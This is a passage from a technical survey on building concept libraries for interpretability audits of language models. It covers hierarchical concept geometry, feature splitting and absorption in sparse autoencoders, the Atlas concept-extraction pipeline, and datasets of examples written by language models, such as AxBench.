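Choosing a level would be easier if models arranged concepts predictably. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that models do this, at least at the final layer. There, the model scores each possible next word or word fragment by multiplying its vector with the activations. Park and colleagues look for a vector for "animal" that makes animal words more likely without changing the relative likelihood of mammal and bird words. If such vectors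 exist, the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" must be perpendicular to the vector for "animal".

Suppose the vectors have three numbers each:

- animal = (3, 0, 0)
- mammal = (3, 2, 0)
- bird = (3, 0, 2)

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector, (0, 2, 0). The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" share the "animal" part, so their cosine similarity is high (9/13, or about 0.69).

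This affects the choice of negatives. Suppose a mammal detector uses only unrelated things as negatives, and they average (0, 0, 0). The difference of means is (3, 2, 0). Mammals score 13 and unrelated things 0, so the threshold is 6.5. Birds score 9, so the detector misclassifies them as mammals. If birds are the only negatives, the direction becomes (0, 2, −2) and separates mammals from birds, but unrelated things fall exactly on the threshold. The library therefore needs both random negatives and hard negatives, which are examples that resemble the concept but don't contain it. Hard negatives are easy to find in the graph because they are the concept's siblings.

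Park and colleagues tested their theory on two open models, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, using WordNet. Only 593 noun and 364 verb synsets had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, so most of WordNet was too narrow for the test. They estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words. The remaining words lay close to the predicted position along the vector, while random words lay close to zero. In Gemma, moving the activations from "plant" towards "animal" changed the relative scores of plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, but those of mammal and reptile words by only −0.06.

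The perpendicular directions were more controversial, because almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* repeated the analysis with emotions and with groups of random words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and found much the same pattern.

In a reply, Park accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines and described new ones. When a random concept replaced the parent, the perpendicular pattern disappeared, so the number of dimensions alone can't explain it. When the word vectors were shuffled, the pattern remained, because every word on the child's list was also on the parent's. This overlap is enough to produce right angles even from meaningless data. Park and colleagues then drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that the parent's list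 no longer contained all of the child's. With these samples, the pattern disappeared for shuffled vectors but not for real ones.

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) still call the results trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. The last control is good evidence against that, though it also shows that the original pattern proved very little.

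Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the pattern is real but give it a simpler cause. Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to appear near each other in text. They proved that, if this tendency weakens steadily with distance in the hierarchy, the strongest directions of variation will separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and weaker ones will separate narrower groups, such as birds and fish. They found this order in Gemma 2B and in word2vec, a much older method that learns word vectors from neighbouring words. A model built from co-occurrence alone also reproduced the near-right angles reported by Park and colleagues. The hierarchy in the vectors therefore doesn't prove that a model has a special mechanism for reasoning about kinds of things. The order also suggests that narrow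 distinctions need more examples, or better matched ones, because they account for less of the variation.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes another view, in which a concept is a region bounded by its attributes and a narrower concept lies inside a broader one.

### Hierarchies in the inner layers

Audits usually look at a model's inner layers, and many concepts have names longer than one word. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) covers both inner layers and multi-word names. The study used locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics in four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each domain and level, the researchers fitted a linear map from the activations for a narrow concept, such as "Tokyo", to those for its parent, "Japan", in a later layer.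 Running the map backwards gave a direction for each parent. To prevent memorisation, they trained and tested on different branches, for example training on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on Asia and Africa.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this method identified the right parent 75% of the time. A linear classifier reached 55%, even though its training data included some of the test data, and averaging the activations of each parent's children reached 40%. These results are a clear change from 2021, when Aspillaga and colleagues failed to recover WordNet's structure with linear methods. However, they are somewhat optimistic, because Sakata and colleagues kept only the cases that the model could already answer in a multiple-choice test.

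A detector for a broad category can work well in a model whose answers barely respond to edits to that category's direction. Sakata and colleagues subtracted the direction of a concept's true parent in the hierarchy, added that of another parent, and checked whether the model now preferred the new one. For organisms, accuracy in identifying the parent was at least 0.75 in all four models, but the intervention succeeded 65% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B and only 12% in Qwen3 14B.

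Changing one level can also affect the levels above. When Sakata and colleagues edited the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to move Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, the model also preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia and Africa to Asia. Across the location tests where the country, region and continent were all supposed to change, the model preferred the new country to the original 30% of the time, the new region 56% and the new continent 63%.

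### Splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

Hierarchies cause a different problem when an audit starts from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) distinguish two effects in *A is for Absorption*.

In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. A feature for "math" may turn into one for "algebra" and one for "geometry". This can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a capital "L" and another for a lowercase "l", and an auditor can use both. But the general concept may disappear from the list. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes an SAE with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general, and notes that splitting gets worse as the SAE gets bigger.

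In feature absorption, the broad feature remains but doesn't respond to some of the cases it should cover. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B had a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" and responded to most words beginning with S, but not to "short". A separate feature for "short" contained the first-letter information instead. When Chanin and colleagues removed this information from the "short" feature, the feature no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of the word.

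This happens because an SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately with as few active features as possible. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal, and a quarter of these, or 5% of all inputs, mention a dog.

- With one feature for "animal" and one for "dog", the average number of active features per input is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.
- With one feature for "animal except dog" and one for "dog, including its animal part", it is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

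Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the second. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with an SAE trained on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the SAE's latent for the broader feature did not activate when the narrower one was present.

To measure absorption in real models, they trained a probe to recognise the first letter of a word and looked for words that the probe classified correctly but the SAE's letter features missed. A case counted only if a single other feature clearly supplied the missing information. For each letter, the absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly identified as starting with that letter. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and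 was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. A later review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, puts the highest average rates at about 0.35. The true rates are probably higher, because the measure misses cases where several features share the information.

If a feature activates on every animal except dogs, an auditor who looks only at the inputs that activate it most strongly would label it "animal" and never notice the exception. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a feature for Asia that leaves out India. A library with narrow concepts under each broad one can expose such gaps, because the auditor can test the "animal" feature on dogs, cats and horses separately. Unlike SAE training, training a probe on labelled animals doesn't reward it for ignoring dogs, and in the study of first-letter recognition, none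 of the SAEs matched the probes.

Work from 2026 treats both effects as consequences of the objective. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrow features means "none of the others". Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, study the opposite loss, also under the name of absorption, in which "apple", "banana" and "pear" merge into a single "fruit" feature. They predict that one shared feature becomes cheaper than separate ones when the penalty λ for each active feature exceeds

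λ_c = α²k / (k − 1),

where k is the number of narrow concepts active at once and α measures how much each differs from the shared direction. The formula compares two costs. Separate features cost λk, while a shared one costs λ plus an error of α² for each narrow concept. With k = 3 and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.25 × 3 / 2 = 0.375. In artificial data, the switch came within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings they tested.

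Changes to training can reduce these effects. *C²R* (2026) adds a training term that promotes consistent feature selection across inputs in an SAE, and reports much less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

Absorption rates use probes as the standard, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that an SAE can disagree with a list of concepts and still describe the model correctly. If a model handles dogs separately from other animals, an SAE that does the same is accurate, and the library's "animal" entry matches the model poorly.

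### One branch at three levels

The organism hierarchy of Sakata and colleagues shows how the number of examples needed and the number of false alarms both grow as concepts get narrower. The hierarchy comes from the data of Park and colleagues, who used WordNet, and has 6 concepts at the broadest level below the top, 87 at the next and 461 at the narrowest. The table assumes 200 positive examples per concept. Its last column gives the expected number of false alarms for an input that mentions no organism, if each detector is wrong 5% of the time.

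| Level | Example | Concepts | Positive examples | False alarms per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Mammal | 6 | 1,200 | 0.3 |
| Middle | Cetacean (whales and dolphins) | 87 | 17,400 | 4.4 |
| Narrow | Dolphin | 461 | 92,200 | 23 |

At the broad level, an auditor could find out whether the model distinguishes mammals from fish and whether an output depends on the difference. But each broad concept covers about 77 narrow ones on average, so 200 examples would include only two or three of each, too few to show that the detector misses bats.

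The middle level could show whether the model groups dolphins with whales or treats rodents differently from primates. Each concept at this level covers about five narrower ones, and each of those has almost 40 examples, which is enough for a rough check.

At the narrow level, an audit could reveal associations with a particular animal, for example that a model reacts to rats but not to other rodents. It would need a very large number of examples, and detectors with an error rate far below 5%. For many species, 200 usable examples may not exist.

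The levels can share examples. A picture of a dolphin is also a positive example for "cetacean" and "mammal", and a picture of a whale is a hard negative for "dolphin". The three levels would need 110,800 positive examples if their examples were collected separately. If every broader concept has narrow ones beneath it, the 92,200 examples for the narrow level can cover all three.

Using more than one level can also expose contradictions. Sakata and colleagues used the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to classify "dolphin", and got "cetacean" at the middle level, which is correct, but "fish" at the broad level. They would have missed the error if their library had only the middle level, and with only the broad level they would not have known that the model had the right information.

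For a general audit, the middle level is usually the best place to start, and the builder can add narrow concepts where the audit's purpose calls for them. If the detectors can't tell two sibling concepts apart on new examples, the builder can merge them, and if a detector keeps missing one sub-type, that sub-type needs its own entry. Builders face the same decision about breadth when they don't use a graph. For Atlas, Monson and colleagues had to choose how finely to cluster the concepts they extracted from text.

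### What the graphs leave out

Knowledge graphs are most useful for concepts that name things. According to *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (2025), WordNet contained over 99.8% of the nouns that people used in a set of recorded design discussions. But its nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs form four separate networks with few links between them, and the nouns have by far the largest and deepest hierarchy. WordNet is therefore much less useful for finding concepts broader or narrower than an adjective like "sarcastic".

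Even when a graph has the right entry, retrieval can produce the wrong examples. The Wikipedia article on sarcasm describes it in sentences that aren't sarcastic, so a detector trained on them would respond to a serious discussion of irony and might miss a sarcastic reply. The same is true of flattery, deception and most other tones and intentions. Photographs don't solve the problem, because a tag can record that two people are shaking hands but not that one of them means to cheat the other.

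Abstract traits such as honesty or ambition usually have an entry and a definition in a knowledge graph, but no obvious set of examples. ConceptNet covers motives more directly, with relations such as "desires" and "motivated by goal". However, these relations record general facts about what people want and don't label particular sentences as expressing those desires.

Behaviour is harder still, because it often depends on the situation. Whether a chatbot is giving in to a user who is wrong depends on what the user said, what is true and what the chatbot said earlier. A graph is unlikely to have a node for this behaviour, and no single sentence could illustrate it. Such concepts are often the most important for auditing language models, and their examples have to come from real conversations or from text written for the purpose.

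## Extracting concepts from a training corpus

A collection of text can supply both the list of concepts and the examples. The builder has a language model describe millions of passages and then groups the descriptions into concepts, rather than taking a concept from a graph and looking for sentences about it. Each concept comes with the passages it came from, so the examples of sarcasm can include sarcastic forum posts.

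Guide Labs built Atlas this way. It calls itself a "product-focused research company" and develops interpretable language models, and it wanted labelled text for training such a model rather than for auditing existing ones. Its model, Steerling-8B, is trained to make its predictions partly through named concepts. Monson and colleagues described the Atlas pipeline in December 2025, and Madsen and colleagues gave a fuller account with more tests in 2026.

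### What the builders wanted

Madsen and colleagues set five requirements for a library that could supervise the training of a large language model:

- It covers broad themes, such as "machine learning", and narrow ones, such as "gradient clipping for recurrent networks".
- Its concepts apply to a passage within a document, not only to the document as a whole.
- It includes tone, formality and purpose as well as subject matter.
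- It is broad enough for the web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing in the training text.
- People with the right expertise understand the concepts and would want to use them to assess a model.

They found no existing library that met all five criteria. One dictionary of 40,000 concepts consisted of common English words, but a single word can't express an idea that takes several sentences to develop. Libraries for particular tasks had good labels but were far too narrow. One set for news articles, for example, had categories for world, sport, business and technology.

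Their third objection was that the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be statistically prominent without matching any idea people would recognise. Madsen and colleagues also cite evidence that SAEs trained from different random starting points find different features, and that random SAEs do as well as trained ones on some tests. The objection is strongest for their own purpose, because they needed the list before they had a model to extract features from. An auditor already has a model, and a feature that matches no existing concept may be worth investigating.

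### From documents to tags

The sample contained 6.6 million documents: web pages, academic and encyclopaedic text, mathematics, code, and questions with answers. Long documents contain several unrelated ideas, and language models tend to reduce them to a general summary. The software therefore split each document into chunks, adding whole sentences until a chunk reached about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words). The limit was 256 tokens for mathematics and code, where one idea often takes more space. This produced 44 million chunks.

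Mistral-Small-3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, then wrote short tags for each chunk by filling in a form with about four to six fields. The fields depended on the kind of text. Those for web pages were the main topic, purpose, tone and minor topics, while those for mathematics included the type of problem and the proof technique. For example, one passage retells a Mesopotamian myth in which a farmer and a god compete for the goddess Inanna. Its tags included "mesopotamian-mythology" for the topic, "mythological-summary" for the purpose and "character-conflicts" as a minor topic.

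The choice of model depended mostly on reliability. Microsoft's Phi models got stuck repeating themselves, and Qwen2.5-7B often returned the wrong number of fields. An error rate of 1% would have spoiled 440,000 chunks. Mistral was the smallest model tested that followed the format.

The result was about 500 million tags, or roughly 11 per chunk. Of these, 14 million were distinct, and only about a million appeared more than 15 times. Many were near-duplicates, such as "missing pet" and "missing pet incident". The builders accepted this redundancy because they prioritized recall. They wanted a tag for every idea in a chunk, even if some tags were poor, because later steps can merge duplicates but can't restore an idea that was never tagged.

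### From tags to concepts

The next stage reduced 14 million tags to fewer than 34,000 concepts.

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Different tags | 14 million |
| Clusters of tags | 80,000 |
| Clusters that passed the coherence test | 62,557 |
| Concepts after the first round of merging | About 39,000 |
| Concepts after the last round | About 33,600 |

An embedding model turned each tag into a list of 768 numbers, so that tags with similar meanings lay close together. K-means clustering then grouped the tags. This method starts with k points as centres, assigns every tag to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its tags, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

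The user has to choose k, the number of clusters. With k = 100, the average cluster would contain 140,000 tags, and with k = 80,000, about 175. The builders tried nine values between 100 and 100,000. Standard measures of cluster quality couldn't distinguish between nearby values, so the builders had Mistral rate from 1 to 10 how well samples of tags from each cluster belonged together. The ratings stopped improving between 40,000 and 80,000 clusters, and the builders chose 80,000.

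They kept a cluster only if the tags closest to its centre scored at least 9, a random sample at least 8, and the tags farthest from the centre at least 7. This removed 17,443 clusters, or 22% of the total. A real concept is lost here if k-means mixed its tags with unrelated ones and no other cluster covers it.

Mistral then read a sample of 50 to 100 tags from each remaining cluster, weighted towards frequent tags, and wrote a name of up to six words and a one-sentence description for the cluster. Many of the resulting concepts were still duplicates. To find them, the software embedded each concept's name and description and linked the concept to any of its 20 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.95. An algorithm searched these links for closely connected groups, and a language model wrote a single name and description for each group. The builders repeated this with thresholds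 of 0.90 and then 0.85, so that the clearest duplicates merged first.

Merging through links can combine concepts that are not very similar. Suppose A is linked to B and B to C, each with a similarity of s. The similarity between A and C can then be as low as 2s² − 1, which is 0.805 for s = 0.95 but only 0.445 for s = 0.85. The last round is therefore the most likely to erase a distinction that an auditor might need.

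### One tag from start to finish

One of the sampled chunks comes from a scientific paper on how tides make moons wobble. The chunk mentions "icy satellites", and Mistral gave it the tag "icy-satellites", among others.

1. The software removed the hyphen, so that differently punctuated versions of the tag became one.
2. The embedding model placed "icy satellites" near other tags about ice in space. Monson and colleagues give "frozen planet" and "interstellar ice diffusion" as examples of tags that belong with it.
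3. The tag's final concept was "Planetary moons", with the description "Natural satellites with icy compositions".
4. The chunk became a positive example of "Planetary moons".

The name and description don't match. Earth's moon, which is mostly rock, fits the name but not the description, so two careful annotators could label a passage about it differently. If "interstellar ice diffusion" did end up in the same cluster, passages about interstellar ice would also count as examples of moons.

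The myth about Inanna lost information in another way when its tag "goddess-suitors" became "Divine Feminine Figures", although the suitors are male. Monson and colleagues chose these passages to illustrate their method, so such errors are probably not rare.

### Learning from positive labels only

The tags covered only the sampled documents, while the whole training corpus had about 11 billion chunks, 250 times as many as the sample. The builders therefore trained a much smaller annotator model, based on an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters. It turns each chunk into a list of numbers, compares this with a similar list for each content concept, and assigns the concepts that match best. To create the training data, the builders labelled each chunk with the concepts derived from its tags. They selected about 2.9 million chunks, favouring rare concepts, and set aside 597,000 of them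 for testing.

Mistral may not have labeled every concept in a chunk, so a chunk with no label for "irony" may still contain irony. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes everything without a label as "unknown" rather than "negative".

An annotator trained only on the positives can get a perfect score by assigning every concept to every chunk. One trained to treat all unlabelled chunks as negatives learns to repeat Mistral's omissions. Positive-unlabelled learning avoids both problems by estimating how much of the error comes from true negatives.

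Suppose a concept is present in 10% of all chunks. The software calculates the average penalty the annotator would get if the concept were absent from every chunk, which is 0.30. The same calculation for the known positives alone gives 2.0. Positives make up 10% of the chunks, so they account for 0.10 × 2.0 = 0.20 of the first figure. The remaining 0.10 comes from chunks that really lack the concept, and the annotator is trained to reduce that part. It can become negative when a model memorises its examples, so the version used for Atlas keeps it at or above zero.

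The calculation requires an estimate of how common the concept is. It also assumes that the known positives are typical of all positives. This is doubtful for Atlas, because Mistral probably detected a concept more often where it was prominent.

Labels that Mistral missed also distort the evaluation. Suppose the annotator assigns "orbital mechanics" to 100 chunks and is right about 90 of them, but Mistral had given only 60 of those 90 that label. Precision, the share of assignments that are correct, is then measured as 60% instead of 90%. Madsen and colleagues therefore used such figures only to compare training runs.

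An auditor who takes a probe's negatives from the unlabelled chunks has the same problem. Suppose Mistral labels only half of the chunks that contain a concept. If 1% of all chunks contain the concept, only about 0.5% of the unlabelled ones do, which does little harm. But if 80% of all chunks contain it, as may happen with a neutral tone, two-thirds of the unlabelled ones do too, so someone has to check the negatives for common concepts.

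### How accurate the labels are

At each stage, a language model rated how strongly a tag or concept was present in a chunk, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text).

| What the judge rated | Ratings | Average | Chunks averaging at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | 21.3 million | 3.62 | 99.9% |
| Concepts inherited from tags | 12.2 million | 3.50 | 99.7% |
| Concepts assigned by the annotator to new chunks | 4.93 million | 2.94 | 95.5% |

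The figures in the last column are high because a chunk needs an average score of only 2 to pass. A score of 2 means that a concept is weakly or tangentially present, perhaps as a passing mention. A chunk can also pass with some wrong labels, since three concepts that score 1, 1 and 4 average 2. The builders set the pass mark low so that minor details would count. That may be acceptable for training on billions of chunks, but a minimum score of 4, which means "strongly present", would be safer for a probe dataset with a few hundred examples.

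The annotator's average of 2.94 is the most relevant figure for anyone labeling new text, and it is clearly lower than the others. Monson and colleagues had earlier reported that about 97% of the annotator's labels passed, but they measured this on chunks used to train it.

The judge was also the Mistral model that wrote the tags, rated the clusters and named the concepts. If it gets a concept wrong in those steps, it will probably make the same error when judging. People rated samples of 50 chunks at the first two stages, and their scores averaged about 0.4 points higher than the judge's. This suggests that the judge wasn't too generous overall, but 50 chunks are too few to reveal errors in particular concepts. None of these ratings measure recall, which the first stage was designed for, because the judge rated only the labels a chunk had received, not the ones it was missing.

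### Whether people recognise the concepts

A language model can give a convincing name to a meaningless group of tags. Madsen and colleagues tested for this in two phases, using lists of words that are unusually common in a concept's chunks. They ranked each word w for a concept c by its lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "moon" makes up 0.5% of the words in chunks about planetary moons and 0.005% of all words, its lift is 100.

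In the first phase, nine annotators saw the word lists for 100 concepts but not the names. They wrote a name for each list and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. The words seemed to form a recognisable concept in 55% of the 303 responses, were borderline in 27%, and seemed incoherent in 17%. The annotators agreed only moderately. Some concepts also needed specialist knowledge that they may not have had, so a low rating doesn't prove that a concept is meaningless.

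The sample included ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest. Because small areas counted as much as large ones, the 55% is not an estimate for the whole library.

In the second phase, eight people rated from 1 to 5 how well several names fitted each word list, without knowing where the names came from.

| Source of the name | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
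| People in the first phase | 3.50 |
| Another concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| Another concept from the same subject area | 2.08 |
| Deliberately generic name | 1.62 |

Raters preferred the Atlas name to a human one 62% of the time, by the measure Madsen and colleagues used for paired comparisons. The lead was smallest for concepts whose words had seemed incoherent in the first phase. This is reassuring because a model that merely invented plausible names should have done no better on coherent lists than on incoherent ones.

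But Mistral had the advantage of reading the clusters' tags before naming them, while the people had seen only the word lists. The result shows that the Atlas names fit the evidence well, not that Mistral is better at naming than people. The second phase also covered only 34 concepts, about 0.1% of the library, and tested the names rather than the labels on particular chunks. Madsen and colleagues accept that users still need to check individual concepts or subject areas.

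### Outside use and criticism

All of these tests come from Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the result. The company's *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) also demonstrates an audit, which identifies the concepts behind harmful answers from Steerling-8B and then changes those concepts' activations to prevent such answers. The researchers acknowledge that success depends on the quality of the concepts and that they have only begun to test the method's reliability.

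Rare concepts were harder to activate, even in the model trained on them. Madsen and colleagues took 72 random concepts and pushed the activations of an early version of Steerling-8B towards each one. About a third of the concepts, mainly less frequent ones, never became active, however hard they pushed. They attributed this to the absence of such pushes in training, and average results improved after they included some. Rare concepts are still likely to be the least reliable ones for an auditor.

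*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), an outside study, used Steerling-8B to test whether interpretability methods could correct a model's errors. It describes the model's 33,732 concepts as "supervised medical concepts", but only about 8% of Atlas, or around 2,700 concepts, is medical. Anyone who takes the whole list for a medical vocabulary will overestimate how finely it divides the field.

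The LessWrong user simulus objected in *simulus shortform* that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. Steerling's design partly addresses this objection, because the model scores each possible next word by adding up contributions from its concepts. However, Madsen and colleagues recognise a related danger that the variable called "sports" could also carry information about gender, so its name would describe only part of what affects the output. An auditor who uses Atlas to test an ordinary model avoids this problem, because the labels were not used to train that model.

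### What the corpus put into the list

Madsen and colleagues sorted the library's concepts using the Library of Congress Classification, which arranges books by subject. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. Analysis, geometry and algebra alone account for more than 3,700 concepts.

They attribute this distribution to the training text rather than to an editorial choice, but it also depends on the choice of sample. The sample was balanced across its categories, so mathematics and code had about as many documents as general web pages. In Steerling's main training run, by contrast, a single collection of original and rewritten web text supplied about 84% of the tokens. The clustering probably favoured technical subjects too. It counted each different tag once, however often the tag occurred, so a field with a large specialist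 vocabulary could fill many clusters.

In *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*, Monson (2026) applied an improved version of the pipeline to 95 million chunks of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. This produced 16,790 concepts, half as many as in the first library. Both the text and the method had changed, so the difference can't be attributed to either one alone.

The average chunk in the new collection has 14.73 labels, almost half of them for tone. Many of these labels carry little information. "Matter-of-fact" applies to 83.58% of chunks, so a detector that always reported it would be right 84% of the time. The release is useful to auditors because it includes the text and an index of each concept's chunks, which number about 84,000 on average. Its documentation, *FineWeb Atlas*, warns that the labels contain errors, especially for rarer concepts.

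The first library has far fewer labels for anything other than subject matter:

| Type of label | Number |
|---|---|
| Content | About 33,606 |
| Tone | About 80 |
| References to demographic groups | 38 |
| Relevant to alignment (whether an AI system behaves as people intend) | 8 |

For the last three types, the builders wrote the lists of concepts themselves instead of extracting them from the text, and a language model picked the relevant entries for each chunk. Atomic and molecular physics has more than 660 concepts, about five times as many as the three lists combined.

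The list also leaves out features of the writing itself. Steerling-8B learned about 100,000 extra concepts without labels, and the examples in Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) include British spelling and typing errors. The designers fixed the number of extra concepts at three for every concept in the library, so the total doesn't measure how much Atlas missed.

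This balance suits an auditor who wants to know which subjects a model associates with an output, but it is little help in recognising behaviour. An honest answer about mortgages and a deceptive one would get the same content labels, and eight alignment labels can't distinguish many kinds of misconduct. The library could still show which subjects a behaviour occurs in. For instance, an auditor with a separate deception detector could use the content concepts to check whether a model deceives users more often about money than about medicine.

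Adding more text of the same kind wouldn't fill the gap, because a 150-token chunk may contain a chatbot's reply without the question. A builder could instead run the pipeline on whole conversations, with fields for what the chatbot does as well as what it talks about. Common habits, such as apologising, would probably form their own clusters. A behaviour that appears in only a few conversations would produce few tags, and k-means would tend to put them in a larger cluster about something else.

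## Writing examples with a language model

When a concept rarely occurs in a corpus, or comes from a list with no accompanying text, the builder can have a language model write the examples. The model needs only a definition, so this also works for behaviour such as flattery, which encyclopaedias describe but rarely give examples of. The drawback is that the examples reflect how the model interprets flattery, as well as its writing style.

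### From a definition to a dataset

The procedure has seven steps.

1. Define the concept precisely enough to settle doubtful cases. The writer model and the people who check its work will both follow the definition.
2. Prompt the model for positives, and keep changing the setting so that they don't all tell the same story.
3. Prompt it for negatives that have the same form and length but lack the concept.
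4. Add hard negatives. For envy, these could include admiration, ambition and complaints about unfair treatment.
5. Relabel every example with a separate prompt that doesn't reveal the intended label, and compare a sample of the results with human labels.
6. Remove examples with the wrong label, near-duplicates and words that give the answer away.
7. Split the examples into training and test sets, keeping related ones together. Otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of the training examples.

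The negative examples in step 3 can lack the concept or show its opposite, and builders disagree about which is better. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) has a model negate the concept and write examples of the negation. *What are They Thinking?*, from a University of Toronto group, has the writer model avoid both the concept and its opposite.

Neutral text is a better default for negative examples than text about the opposite concept, because most text in an audit has nothing to do with any given concept. Suppose ambitious text scores 1 along some direction, neutral text 0 and text about laziness −1. If the negative examples are about laziness, the threshold halfway between the positives and negatives is 0, and neutral text falls exactly on it. If the negatives are neutral, the threshold is 0.5, and the detector rejects both neutral text and text about laziness. Opposites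 can still serve as hard negatives, because text about a lack of ambition shares much of its vocabulary with ambitious text.

### Four ways of building the examples

For *PaCE* (2024), Luo, Ding and colleagues wrote a few sentences for each of a very large number of words. Wu and colleagues took the concepts for their 2025 benchmark, AxBench, from the labels of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Daniel Beaglehole and colleagues chose 512 concepts, made up of fears, experts, moods, places and personas, for a February 2026 study in *Science* (MIT News, *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*). The Toronto group wrote thousands of examples for only four concepts.

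| Build | Concepts | Examples per concept | Negatives | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaCE | 40,000 frequent words | About 30 | None written for the concept | Wikipedia passages in the prompt, for variety |
| AxBench | 500 or 16,000 SAE labels | 144 for training in the smaller set | Text of the same genre | Hard negatives in the test set |
| Beaglehole and colleagues | 512 in five classes | 100–200 positives and as many negatives | Similar prompts without the concept | GPT-4o judges the model's altered answers |
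| Toronto | Ambition, investigation, democracy, envy | 8,296–15,350 | One matching negative for each positive | Relabelling and removal of giveaway words |

PaCE's words are the 40,000 most frequent in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English from the 1960s. GPT-4 wrote about 30 scenarios for each word, or about 1.2 million sentences in total. Madsen and colleagues considered this dictionary of single words too limited for complex ideas.

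Without matched negatives, nothing prevents the direction for "red" from overlapping with the one for "apple". Luo and colleagues deal with the overlap afterwards by explaining each activation with as few concepts as possible. Their software looks for the amounts c that minimise

½‖z − Dc‖² + Ω(c),

where z is the activation, D contains the directions of all the concepts and Ω is a penalty that keeps most amounts at zero. Suppose "red" is (1, 0) and "apple" is (0.6, 0.8). A text that mentions only an apple has the activation (0.6, 0.8), so a detector that simply multiplies and adds gives "red" a score of 0.6. Leaving aside the small effect of the penalty, the decomposition assigns 1 to "apple" and 0 to "red". But if the dictionary had no entry for "apple", the best explanation would include 0.6 of "red". A missing concept can therefore make another one seem present.

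PaCE was designed to change a model's behaviour. GPT-4 sorts the concepts into benign and undesirable ones for a given task, and the software removes the undesirable concepts' contributions from the model's activations.

### AxBench and its detection results

AxBench takes its concepts from short descriptions that a language model wrote for SAE features of Google's Gemma 2 models. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each layer they studied (Concept500) and built a larger set of 16,000 (Concept16K). They classified each concept as text, code or mathematics. A language model then answered instructions from that genre, including the concept in the positive examples and leaving it out of the negative ones. The test set also contains hard negatives, which use an ambiguous word in a sense unrelated to the concept. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative could be a sentence about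 a savings bank.

AxBench measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detection method | Average AUROC on Concept500 |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and to steer | 0.938 |
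| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 |
| SAE feature that has the concept as its label | 0.695 |

The difference of means did as well as any more elaborate method. However, the bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words an example contains and not Gemma's activations, scored less than 0.03 lower. Vocabulary alone therefore identifies most of the generated positives, so a probe's score of 0.94 is weak evidence that Gemma represents the concept as more than a set of typical words.

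### Adding an instruction instead of writing examples

The 512 concepts of Beaglehole and colleagues include fear of buttons, being a medievalist, detached amusement, a fondness for Kuala Lumpur and the persona of Ada Lovelace. Few texts express a fondness for Kuala Lumpur, so the builders used a shortcut. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) reused the data and explain the shortcut in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. Radhakrishnan also co-wrote the *Science* study.

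One method starts with 400 general statements, such as "Truth is objective", and turns each into a prompt that asks for the model's thoughts on it. Half of the prompts begin with an instruction, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and the other half don't. MIT News describes a smaller version with 100 prompts of each type. The same statements work for any concept, so only the instruction has to change.

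The examples don't need separate labeling, because the builder already knows which prompts have the instruction. But those prompts are also longer, and only they tell the model to play a part, so a detector could pick up either of these differences instead of the concept. Davarmanesh and colleagues mention word position as another possible source of differences unrelated to the concept. A builder could reduce the problem by giving each negative example an instruction to adopt a different persona.

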